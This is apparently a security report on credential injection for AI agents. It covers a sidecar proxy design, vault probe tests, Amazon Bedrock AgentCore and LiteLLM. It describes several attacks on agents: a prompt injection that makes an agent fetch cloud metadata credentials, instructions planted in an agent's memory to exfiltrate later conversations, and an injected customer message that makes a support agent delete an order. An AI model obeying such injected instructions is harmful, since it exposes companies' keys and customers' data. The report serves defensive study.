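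The sidecar may also need more work for Amazon Bedrock. Maiti says the agents mainly use the network to call models there, and H4 was a Bedrock key. But his example call goes to Anthropic, and he lists no AWS credentials for the sidecar. A sidecar for Bedrock would have to sign each request, as OpenShell's proxy does for AWS.

Kubernetes can start the sidecar before the agent, and it keeps the sidecar running until the agent has stopped. This order matters because the agent can't make authenticated calls without the sidecar. An administrator can also restart the sidecar without restarting the agent, although calls in progress might fail.

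Maiti acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent can still use the sidecar's interface. The attacker can't copy the keys, but can make any call the sidecar allows until someone stops the agent or blocks its access. As in a Docker sandbox, a malicious script could make these calls too, because the sidecar in Maiti's example doesn't require a secret from the agent.

### How well the pod protects the keys

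Infisical objects to running an agent and its proxy in two containers that share a kernel, and this objection applies to a sidecar. Maiti's design adds gVisor, software that limits a container's contact with the host kernel by handling most of the container's requests in the kernel's place.

gVisor protects the host better than it protects the sidecar. In the gVisor mailing list thread *Block/arch diagram for pod with multiple containers* (Venkatasubramanian, 2024), Kevin Krakauer explained that each pod has one gVisor kernel. Containers in the same pod can't read each other's memory, but Krakauer said they aren't strongly isolated. An attacker who found a flaw in the pod's gVisor kernel might therefore get the keys without escaping to the host.

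Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* offers microVMs as an alternative to gVisor. They wouldn't solve this problem by themselves, because each microVM holds a whole pod, and the agent and sidecar would still share a kernel.

*Agyn* (2026), a paper about an open-source platform for running agents, describes a similar arrangement that divides the secrets further. Each tool server runs in its own sidecar, and the platform gives each secret only to the container that needs it. A compromised GitHub server would give an attacker no view of the Linear server. In Maiti's design, one sidecar holds all of an agent's credentials, so a flaw in that sidecar could expose them all. The platform in *Agyn* also gives each agent its own cryptographic identity, so services behind the platform's gateway can identify which agent made a request.

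### What the other layers add

The sidecar is one of four layers in Maiti's design. On its own, it wouldn't protect the host machine against an escape from the agent's container; gVisor makes such an escape harder. It also wouldn't stop an agent from sending patient records straight to an attacker's server, since that connection needs none of the company's keys.

For this threat, Maiti gives each type of agent a list of permitted network destinations. The research and development agents, for example, can reach only Anthropic, GitHub and Linear. But each list has to include every service the agent uses, and an attacker may have an account at one of them. An operations agent that can reach Telegram could send records to the attacker's account there.

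Maiti enforces the lists with Kubernetes network policies. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, these rules apply equally to every container in a pod, so if the sidecar can reach Anthropic, the agent can too. An attacker could make the agent bypass the sidecar and send patient records to Anthropic under the attacker's own key, and the network policy would allow it.

Putting the proxy in its own pod would prevent this. The company could let the agent's pod connect only to the proxy's pod, and let only the proxy's pod connect to Anthropic. With gVisor, the proxy would also have a separate kernel. But each call would take a longer route, and the company would have to run another pod and make sure other agents couldn't use the proxy.

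Kubernetes network policies also identify outside destinations by IP address, not by domain name. Maiti notes that large services often change their addresses, so the company has to keep updating the lists or use a controller that follows the changes. He says the network layer logs blocked connections, but Kubernetes' own policies can't do this, so another component has to. A policy has no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support it. A simple way to check that a policy works is to try to reach a forbidden address from an agent's container.

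The audit agents' list includes the cloud metadata address, which Tuskira's gateway always blocks. Google Cloud recommends blocking this address for sandboxed code in clusters that use its workload identity system. The healthcare company should have a good reason for making an exception for its most privileged agents.

The remaining layer, **prompt rules**, is meant to keep the agent from following an attacker's instructions. OpenClaw attaches a record of the sender, channel and time to each incoming message, and instructs the model to trust only this record about where the message came from. It labels quoted messages and tool results as untrusted. Five rules reinforce this, including one to ask the user when an instruction is ambiguous.

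Maiti calls this the most brittle layer because it depends on the model obeying the rules. The sidecar and the network rules still work when the model disobeys.

Maiti lists database access as a separate threat, and the sidecar may do little about it. The credentials he lists for the sidecar don't include a database password, and an agent that can query patient records can misuse that access without stealing a key. Google Cloud warns that databases and other services outside a sandbox need their own protection.

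### What Maiti measured

Maiti presents the four layers as a deployed system, but his account of the machine images shows that the sidecar was still a plan:

| | First image, 3 February | Second image, 16 February | Third image, 9 March | Planned Kubernetes system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Shell startup files | Restricted `.env` files | Restricted `.env` files | Sidecar |
| Outgoing connections | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Domain name filtering | List for each pod |
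| Isolation | None | None | Separate user accounts | gVisor |
| Prompt protection | None | None | Written rules | Full framework |

He calls the Kubernetes system the "current migration target", so the 90 days provide no evidence of how well the sidecar works. He bases his claim that the sidecar eliminates the kind of exposure found in the audit on its design. The argument is good for the agent's own files, since an agent that never receives a key can't leave it in a startup file. But moving to the sidecar doesn't delete old copies of keys, and a developer could still paste a new one into the workspace.

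The audit results concern the older virtual machines. The company found and fixed four serious problems in a day. Better images hadn't removed every key from the startup files. Two machines still had keys there on 11 March, almost a month after the second image had moved credentials elsewhere. Maiti doesn't explain why, but a new image doesn't usually change machines that are already running.

Maiti reports that gVisor adds about 2–5 milliseconds to opening a connection, compared with 500–3,000 milliseconds for a model's response, and makes sequential file reads 20–40% slower. He gives no figure for the delay the sidecar adds. He also says that labelling untrusted text at the prompt layer reduced compliance with injected instructions in tests, but not by how much.

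His other evidence is a comparison with published attacks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and unrestricted shell access. In one case, someone took control of an agent by changing their display name to match the owner's. The setup didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and the study was designed to show that such failures were possible, not to measure how often they occur.

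Maiti matches eleven cases from the study to his layers and says that the design directly mitigates nine, but his table supports only eight. Of the other three, he rates one as partly addressed and another as outside the design's scope. The third is helpful cooperation between agents, which needs no defence. He doesn't report repeating the attacks against the finished system.

The table doesn't assign the sidecar to any of the eleven cases. The reason to use it is the keys that the audit found. After the migration, the company could test the sidecar by repeating the audit inside the agents' containers. The audit should find no working keys, including in backups and old workspace files.

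## Corvic Security Vault: testing whether agent code can reach an injected credential

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested credential injection in Corvic Security Vault, a product their company sells. They ran code where the agent runs and had it search for the key. They chose the tests, ran them in their own account and graded the results.

Corvic's vault keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service. The record contains the service's address, the secret, the header used to send the secret, and a status such as "active" or "expired". The agent's code receives only a list of connector identifiers. To make a request, the code names a connector, and the vault adds the secret after the request has left the code's process.

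### Four properties and two experiments

Kenney and colleagues set out to test four properties:

1. Non-observability: code can't read the credential from its environment, from the headers of requests it prepares, or from the usual places on disk.
2. Origin binding: the vault adds the credential to requests for the connector's own service and to no others.
3. No ambient identity: the sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that code could use instead of the vault.
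4. Central lifecycle: Corvic manages each connector's status, type and permissions in one place, and the agent sees them only as descriptions.

None of the probes in the results concerns central lifecycle, so the evidence covers only the other three properties.

Each experiment gave a Python program one connector and a fixed set of probes. One connector was for FRED, a public database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other was for GitHub.

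| | FRED experiment | GitHub experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved address | `api.stlouisfed.org` | `api.github.com` |
| Where the program looked for a key | Environment variables, 12 common credential files, folders for mounted secrets | Environment variables, headers of a prepared request |
| Other addresses it called | Three echo services, two unrelated services, the AWS and Google Cloud metadata addresses | Two echo services, one unrelated service |

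Each probe had a written expected result before it was run. The positive control was an authenticated call to the connector's own service, which should succeed. The negative controls were calls to other addresses, which should arrive without a credential. The negative results mean little unless the positive control works, because a sandbox with no network connection would pass every negative control, and so would a vault that never added a credential to any call.

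### What the probes found

All 16 probes gave the expected result. Kenney and colleagues sort them into seven groups:

| Group | Probes |
|---|---|
| Adding the credential only for the approved host | 5 |
| Process environment | 2 |
| Files and mounted folders | 2 |
| No disclosure to other services | 2 |
| Credential hidden from the calling code | 2 |
| Cloud metadata addresses | 2 |
| Authorized call succeeds | 1 |

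In the authorized call, the program asked GitHub for the signed-in user's profile. The program supplied no `Authorization` header, but GitHub returned the profile, so the vault must have added the credential.

None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables contained a recognizable credential or had a name that suggested a secret. None of the 12 credential files existed, and the program found no mounted secrets. An agent in this sandbox therefore couldn't leak keys the way the healthcare company's machines could.

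The scan for credentials relied partly on the prefixes of common token types. GitHub tokens have such prefixes, so the scan would probably have caught one. A FRED key is a plain string of 32 letters and digits, so the scan would miss it unless the variable's name identified it as a key. But there were only 20 variables, so a person could check them by eye.

The program built a request to GitHub, inspected its headers before sending it, and found no credential. If a library inside the program had added the key, hostile code in the same process could have read it, much as such code can avoid AxonFlow's wrappers.

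An echo service sends back a copy of any request it receives, including the headers. Three such services returned copies with no `Authorization` header and nothing that looked like a token, so the vault wasn't adding its credential to every outgoing request.

In both experiments, the program also requested the list of models from OpenAI, a service unrelated to the GitHub token, and got a missing-authentication error. If the vault had attached the token, OpenAI would more likely have returned an invalid-key error.

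Requests to the AWS and Google Cloud metadata addresses both timed out after six seconds. Kenney and colleagues note that this shows only that the program couldn't reach them during the run, not that the sandbox always blocks them.

### A connector that leaked nothing and did nothing

The call to FRED failed, but the key didn't leak. FRED requires its key as a URL query parameter, and Corvic's connector was set to send it in an `Authorization` header, so FRED returned a missing-key error.

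Kenney and colleagues scored each connector's function and security separately, so this failure isn't one of the 16 probes. They report it as a limit of central storage, since a vault can keep a key safe but still not send it the way a provider requires. An administrator can find such mistakes by making one harmless call through every new connector.

The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence. Because its positive control didn't work, nothing in that run confirms that the vault was adding a credential, and a vault that added nothing would have passed the same echo tests. The GitHub experiment is better evidence for origin binding, because the vault signed the program in to GitHub and sent nothing to two echo services.

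### What the tests left out

Sixteen hand-picked probes can't show how often the vault would fail. Kenney and colleagues didn't repeat them to see whether the results varied, or test the vault under heavy use. They also list several kinds of attack that they didn't try:

- Redirects. An approved service can answer with an instruction to try another address, and a careless proxy might send the credential there too.
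- DNS rebinding. An attacker changes the network address behind a domain name after the proxy has checked it, so that the request goes to a different machine.
- Capture of renewed sign-ins. Many services issue short-lived tokens that software has to renew, and an attacker might intercept the new one.
- A compromised destination. An attacker who controls an approved service receives the real credential with every call.

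The echo services in the experiments weren't approved destinations, so the tests don't show whether a key can leak back through an approved service's response, as it can with Docker's proxy. Corvic could test this with a dummy secret in a connector for an echo service.

The probes also tested the vault only from the agent's side. Kenney and colleagues make no claims about how Corvic encrypts stored secrets, separates one customer from another, controls its administrators' access or keeps its audit log. They mention that in June 2024 the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to secrets its users had stored there and advised those affected to replace them. Keeping keys away from agents wouldn't have prevented that access.

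Others could repeat most of the work, because the probes need no special access to Corvic's systems. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, argues that customers need ways to test a cloud provider's controls when the same company supplies the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security. Her argument also applies to Corvic, which supplies both the sandbox and the vault.

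### The before-and-after scores

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so the highest possible score is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Sending a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
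| Discovery of a credential in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leaks through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The scores are the authors' judgments, not measurements. The experiments support the low score for discovering a credential in the environment, but they included no prompt injections, so the 12 for prompt injection is only opinion. The scale only ranks threats, so a score of 12 doesn't mean about half the risk of a 25.

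The prompt injection score is open to question in another way. A score of 25 means that likelihood and impact were both rated 5. The only way to get 12 from two whole numbers up to 5 is to multiply 3 by 4, so both ratings must have fallen. A vault gives an attacker less to steal, which is a good reason to lower the impact. But it doesn't make a model any less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so the lower likelihood makes sense only if it refers to the chance of harm and not the chance that an injection works.

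The two highest remaining scores are for over-privileged connectors and prompt injection. Together, these let an attacker do damage without the key.

### A destructive call without a key

Suppose a shop's support agent answers questions about orders. Its connector holds a token that can read, change and delete any order. A customer's message contains a prompt injection, and the agent sends a request to delete order 8412:

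```
Leaving the sandbox
  DELETE /v1/orders/8412
  Host: orders.example.com

Leaving the vault
  DELETE /v1/orders/8412
  Host: orders.example.com
  Authorization: Bearer <real token>
```

The order system checks the token and deletes the order. A vault that allowed this authorized misuse could still pass all 16 of Corvic's probes, because the agent never saw the token and the vault sent it only to the approved address.

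Kenney and colleagues connect it to the confused-deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write in a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the name of a billing file in the same folder, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the company's billing records.

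The support agent is in the same position. The customer has no right to delete orders but can send text to the agent, which acts with the shop's authority. Hiding the token doesn't change this, since Hardy's user didn't have a secret either.

### Limiting what a call can do

The simplest remedy is a token with fewer permissions. If the shop gave the support agent a token that could only read orders, the order system would refuse the deletion whatever the agent or the vault did. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and tokens tied to individual users instead of a shared administrator's token. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, similarly wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs need fewer, according to Observer.

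Some services offer only one kind of key, which can do everything. The vault, or another component between the agent and the service, then has to check each request. Kenney and colleagues advise checking the host, the method (the part of a request that distinguishes reading from deleting, for example) and the path, along with whose data the request concerns and how much of it. The shop's rules might produce these decisions:

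| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| `GET /v1/orders/8412`, for the customer who placed the order | Allow |
| `GET /v1/orders/8412`, for a different customer | Refuse |
| `POST /v1/refunds`, $30 | Allow |
| `POST /v1/refunds`, $900 | Ask a person |
| `DELETE /v1/orders/8412` | Refuse |

The component can't distinguish the two refunds by method and path alone, because the amount is in the request body. Method and path are even less useful for services that use GraphQL, a query language in which reads and writes usually go to the same path with the same method, so there the component has to read the query itself.

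Limiting how many orders the agent can read is also useful. Without a limit, an attacker who got past the order ownership check could make the agent read 50,000 orders one at a time, and every request would look normal.

The rules have to be enforced outside the model, because an attacker who can persuade the model to delete an order can also persuade it that the rules allow the deletion. Kenney and colleagues cite CaMeL, a research design that works out the permitted steps from the user's request and checks each tool call against them. If a staff member asked the agent to summarize the complaint about order 8412, the permitted steps would include reading the complaint, and nothing written in it could add a deletion.

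Human approval suits calls that are rare and hard to undo. Kenney and colleagues would require it for money transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, permission changes, bulk exports, changes to live systems and expensive calls. The approver should see the actual request, with the order number and the amount, because the model's description may repeat the attacker's story. The approval should cover only that request, or the agent could get approval for a $90 refund and then send one for $900. If the agent asks 200 times a day, people will start approving requests without reading them, so the shop should let small refunds through automatically.

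Kenney and colleagues didn't test whether Corvic's vault can enforce rules like these. They think the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt injection benchmark against agents that use the vault, which would replace the score of 12 with a measurement.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: credentials from the metadata service

The cloud metadata addresses didn't respond in Corvic's sandbox. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, any code could get real credentials by requesting them from the metadata address.

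Programs on cloud servers often need other services in the same account, such as file storage. To avoid storing a key on each server, the cloud provider runs a metadata service at an address that only the server can reach. A program requests temporary credentials from this service, and they carry the permissions of a role that an administrator has assigned to the server. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, explains that AgentCore delivers credentials to each agent's microVM this way, and that anything else running in the microVM can read them too.

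This is convenient for ordinary software but undermines credential injection. Even if a company keeps its GitHub and Stripe keys in a vault, an attacker could still use the agent's cloud identity, perhaps to read the vault itself.

Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated such an attack, which they named AgentCorruption. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), they began with a public agent, such as a customer-service chatbot, that could fetch web pages. With a single malicious prompt, they made the agent fetch its own temporary credentials from the metadata service. The default role was so broad that these credentials worked on every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. The researchers could run those agents, read their conversations, download their source code and get API keys from AWS's store of secrets.

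They also planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory that made the agent send copies of later conversations to an outside address. Replacing the stolen credentials wouldn't remove these instructions, so a company recovering from such an attack would also have to check its agents' memories.

Unit 42 had already criticized the default roles. It found that AgentCore's starter toolkit, which sets up new agents automatically, created roles that let any agent read other agents' memories and run code in any of the account's code interpreters. Each interpreter has its own role, so an agent with few permissions could use an interpreter with more. An attacker could therefore use the interpreter as a confused deputy without stealing anything from it. AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation.

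The repair took much longer for the permissions than for the metadata service, as the dates from Unit 42, Spcnet.it and SC Media show:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | Unit 42 reports the broad default roles to AWS | Unit 42 |
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity Labs reports its attack to AWS | Spcnet.it |
| By February 2026 | AWS moves AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service | SC Media |
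| September 2026 | AWS deals with the excessive permissions | SC Media |
| 8 October 2026 | Zenity Labs publishes its findings | Spcnet.it |

Unit 42 and Zenity Labs were probably describing the same roles. If so, AWS took about ten months to narrow them. Spcnet.it found no reports of attackers using the flaw.

The newer version of the metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a program to request a session token before requesting credentials. This stops many attacks through web-fetching tools, which usually can't make the token request. It doesn't stop an agent that can run code. BeyondTrust shows that code in the microVM can complete both steps and get the credentials. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports flaws in AgentCore's SDK that could let an attacker run commands in a sandbox and then reach those credentials.

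Blocking the agent's network access may not be enough either. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes an AgentCore code interpreter that could reach AWS's file storage but not some of its other services. The researchers realized that an attacker who copied the role's credentials out of the sandbox could use them elsewhere, including for permissions that the network rules had made unusable inside it.

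The role's permissions therefore limit the damage more reliably than the metadata service does. AWS's change in September stopped the default role from running other agents, reading their private conversations and opening stored secrets at will. At its conference later in the year, AWS announced a service that gives each agent and sub-agent its own identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Separate identities help only if each has a narrow role. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders doesn't need to download another agent's source code.

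Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes a campaign in October and November 2026 in which attackers' AI agents tried to reach metadata services through flaws in other companies' AI software. A company checking its sandboxes should try both versions of the AWS metadata request from inside. Corvic's probe used only the older version, which would now fail on AgentCore too, even though code there can still get credentials with the newer one.

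## LiteLLM: attacks on a gateway that stores many provider keys

Credential injection keeps secrets away from agents by storing them in a gateway, so one break-in can expose them all. LiteLLM is one such gateway. During 2026, attackers twice published versions of it that stole credentials, and researchers found several flaws that gave outsiders or ordinary users powers meant for administrators.

### What the gateway holds

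LiteLLM connects to more than 100 model providers, according to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), an account of research at the cloud security company Wiz. Wiz's data show LiteLLM in about a third of cloud environments. A single gateway can hold a key for every provider a company uses. It handles every prompt and answer, and can connect agents to databases, code repositories and other tools. An administrator controls the gateway with a master key.

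Suppose a company's 30 agents use models from four providers through one gateway. Someone who steals one agent's gateway key gets only that agent's access, but an intruder who steals the gateway's stored provider keys can use all four provider accounts and bypass the gateway's limits. Only the limits the company has set at the providers still apply.

The damage can also spread beyond the provider accounts. Shriki points out that LiteLLM runs Python code supplied by administrators and can forward requests to addresses inside the company's network. An intruder could use these features to reach systems unrelated to AI.

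### March: two poisoned releases

Developers often install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI). The project published new versions there using a long-lived token, which it lost through Trivy, a security scanner it ran during automated builds.

On 19 March, attackers changed the version labels in a repository that build systems use to run the Trivy security scanner, so projects that requested a familiar version received a malicious one, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) attributes both this attack and the one on LiteLLM to a group named TeamPCP, and reports that the group moved 75 of the repository's 76 labels. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the compromised scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. LiteLLM's build system had the same weakness as an agent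 with a key in its environment, because outside code ran where it could read a secret.

The attackers used the token on 24 March to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They didn't change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that both versions had malicious code in the part that runs the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started.

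Because of a mistake in that file, each time it ran, it started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk reports that a developer whose machine froze this way traced the problem to LiteLLM and published a warning. Without the mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### How long the March versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, which would mean they were available until about 13:11. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and imposed the quarantine itself. PyPI also says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after upload, which is already longer than 40 minutes.

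The download count also supports PyPI's account. Developers normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, or about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone.

Some longer estimates may include the time until the packages were deleted. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00, a sensible precaution even though PyPI had quarantined the packages well before then.

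Downloads may outnumber victims, since a build system can download the same package many times a day. But the download count shows how quickly a poisoned release can spread. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations requested the latest version instead of a specific one.

### Stolen from the machine, or stolen from the gateway

In March, the malicious code searched any machine that ran it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) lists its targets, including SSH keys, `.env` files, database settings, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. A similar attack on any popular Python package would have found the same things, so most of the harm had little to do with LiteLLM's role as a gateway.

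A developer could have been affected without running a gateway, because LiteLLM also works as a library and some AI tools install it automatically as a dependency. On such a machine, the malicious code could steal the developer's own keys, but not a whole company's unless the developer had them.

On a gateway server, the same code could find provider keys in environment variables and configuration files, along with the password to the gateway's database. LiteLLM says customers who used its official Docker image, a ready-made package for running the gateway, were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. A company that installed the gateway from PyPI during the attack would not have had this protection.

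Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March attack. Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. An employee's password in a configuration file could be enough to link a company to the archive, so a link doesn't mean the thieves broke into that company's main systems.

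### Flaws in the gateway's own checks

Other flaws affected the gateway directly. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its software and started paying outside researchers for reports of serious flaws. LiteLLM and Shriki describe these problems, among others:

| Flaw | What an attacker needs | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | A gateway with an optional sign-in method turned on | Bypasses authentication | 1.83.0 |
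| CVE-2026-42208 | Access to the gateway's check of API keys | Runs commands in the gateway's database | 1.83.7 |
| Host-header flaw | A gateway that meets three conditions, including accepting any `Host` header | Reaches management functions without signing in | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access to the gateway's tool service | Opens a session without a valid key | A later release |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator access | Runs code with full rights on the gateway | A later release |

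CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in the database lookup that LiteLLM uses to check gateway keys. Because the flaw was in this check, an attacker presumably didn't need a valid key to exploit it. The database can also contain provider credentials, which makes the flaw more serious.

The SQL injection flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. LiteLLM had told companies recovering from the March attack to use version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later version it had verified. Version 1.82.6 had no malware, but it had the flaw. So did 1.83.0, the clean version that LiteLLM released on 30 March. A company that chose either one and stopped updating would have remained vulnerable.

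### A flaw in passing credentials through

CVE-2026-59822 arose from LiteLLM's support for two kinds of credentials. Agents can reach tools through LiteLLM with either a gateway key or a token from a service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM passes on to the tool's server. LiteLLM treated any credential that wasn't a valid gateway key as a service token and accepted the caller, even if the credential was meaningless text.

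The caller then had an identity with no name or assigned permissions, but could still use any tool an administrator had made available to everyone. Shriki says LiteLLM recommends this setting for low-risk tools such as calendars and internal knowledge bases. If a company also used the setting for a database, an outsider could query it. If the gateway supplied the database password, the attacker wouldn't need to steal it, and the gateway would be a confused deputy.

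Wiz found hundreds of vulnerable gateways on the internet and saw attackers exploit the flaw on its honeypots. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of those attackers are known to use. A company deciding which update to install first should give that listing more weight than a severity score, because the score usually estimates how bad an attack could be and doesn't show whether anyone has tried it.

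Wiz examined 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways and found that 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no key, so an attacker could get in without exploiting a software flaw. If no one had set up authentication, LiteLLM treated every visitor as an administrator, a default it has since changed. On those gateways, CVE-2026-59821 would have let a stranger run code on the server.

### October: administrative access and misdirected keys

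In October 2026, Check Point, which had reported the base URL flaw in Claude Code, drew attention to two more flaws in LiteLLM. CVE-2026-35029 gave users with few permissions access to administrative functions. CVE-2026-59823 could make the gateway send provider keys to an attacker's server. Woollacott (2026) reported in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that users should install the fixes immediately.

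LiteLLM rates CVE-2026-35029 as high severity and says an attacker needs a valid gateway key to exploit it, though some press reports called both flaws critical. LiteLLM fixed CVE-2026-35029 in version 1.83.0, more than six months before the October reports.

The need for a valid key is less reassuring in a company with many agents, because each agent has one. An attacker who uses prompt injection to make an agent run code might obtain its key, and could then use the flaw to gain administrative access despite the key's limits.

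CVE-2026-59823 concerns the same problem that Docker and OpenShell address by binding each key to a destination. Encrypting the gateway's database wouldn't help, because the gateway decrypts each key before sending it.

### A second poisoned release

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company's investigation traced the attack to a key that it had forgotten to revoke. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, give these dates:

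| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key for an internal tool that runs agents |
| Soon afterwards | Staff remove the file and note that the key needs revoking, but nobody revokes it |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and takes a GitHub token |
| 21 October, about 11:40 UTC | The attacker publishes the malicious release |
| 21 October, shortly before 13:00 UTC | LiteLLM discovers it |

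The key had been exposed for 136 days when the attacker used it. The internal tool, LiteLLM Agent Platform, needed access to GitHub only so that agents could submit code changes for review, but the company had given it a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organization. With that token, the attacker could control every repository.

The attacker then collected more secrets from the company's build systems, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker had searched other internal systems mainly for keys to model providers.

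The March fixes didn't prevent the October attack. After the first attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces a long-lived publishing token with short-lived ones. That makes a stolen token much less useful, but this time the attacker controlled the system that requested the tokens.

LiteLLM normally required two people to approve a release, one of them using a special account tied to a device in its office. That week, it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though that would have been easier to detect.

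### Damage from the October release

The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). This time, LiteLLM's official Docker images were also affected, and they stayed available until 14:20 because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

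The Docker images made this attack more dangerous for gateways than the March one. One of the poisoned images had the tag `main-stable`, which suggests a safe version, and a company that downloaded it would have run the malware on its gateway. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

Help Net Security reports that the malware looked for sign-in files belonging to Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to copy stored credentials and model settings from LiteLLM's database, so the attackers were targeting the gateway itself as well as the secrets found on an ordinary machine. Researchers cautioned that the code proves the malware tried this, but not that it succeeded on any particular gateway.

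About four and a half hours after data left the victims' machines, the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials and checking whether they gave access to models on Bedrock. In a few cases, the attacker also listed users and access keys in the AWS account, which could be a step towards a larger break-in.

Artex, the campaign in which attackers' AI agents tried to reach cloud metadata services, also targeted LiteLLM and the AI platform Dify. Its operators reused stolen keys to pay for further searching, so one victim could end up paying for an attack on the next. A spending limit at the provider would therefore help protect later targets as well as the victim's own budget.

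### Secrets in logs, outages and higher bills

LiteLLM has also exposed credentials by accident. On 18 March, six days before the first poisoned release, LiteLLM reported that some custom content filters could copy a request's headers into spending logs and monitoring records. The headers could contain plaintext keys, which anyone with access to those logs or records could read. The company listed the problem's duration as unknown.

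An agent can also put a secret in the logs. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM found while investigating the October attack that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a message body. LiteLLM at first thought the attacker had found GitHub tokens this way, but later traced the first theft to the agent tool.

The attempt to keep credentials out of logs later contributed to an outage. In August, LiteLLM changed its software to remove credentials from records of failed model calls, but a mistake in the change made those records roughly double in size with each retry. In September, one customer had a failing provider, and its gateways lost contact with Redis, their shared data store. The records grew until one process was using 61 GB of memory. Servers stopped repeatedly over three days, and the customer's users saw thousands of errors.

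A gateway can also waste money while appearing to work normally. In July, two versions of LiteLLM interfered with prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its work on text that an agent sends repeatedly. For Claude Code on Bedrock, the share of requests that benefited from caching fell from about 90% to 25–45%, and affected teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so the problem showed up only in the bill and the cache statistics. LiteLLM fixed it after six days.

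The last two failures could also affect passthrough, because the gateway still processes each request even when the agent uses its own provider key.

### The same attacks under passthrough

Passthrough would have exposed fewer keys in some of these attacks and more in others:

| Event | Gateway with stored keys | Passthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the gateway's database | All provider keys in it, if the thief can decrypt them | No provider keys, unless they are in logged messages |
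| An intruder controls the gateway for an hour | Every stored key | The keys that agents send during that hour |
| A caller changes where the gateway sends a request | The stored key for that request | Only the caller's own key |
| Malware runs on an agent's machine | The agent's gateway key | The agent's provider key, and often a gateway key |
| The gateway logs request headers | Gateway keys | Provider keys |

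For example, if the 30 agents each have their own provider key and only 12 make a call during an hour-long break-in, the intruder gets 12 keys. If the break-in lasts a month, the intruder will probably get all 30. An intruder with administrative access could also change the provider's address, so that each agent's next call sends its key to the intruder.

Recovery is slower under passthrough. The company may not know which 12 keys the intruder saw, especially if the intruder changed the logs, so it may have to replace all 30 instead of the four that a gateway with stored keys would hold.

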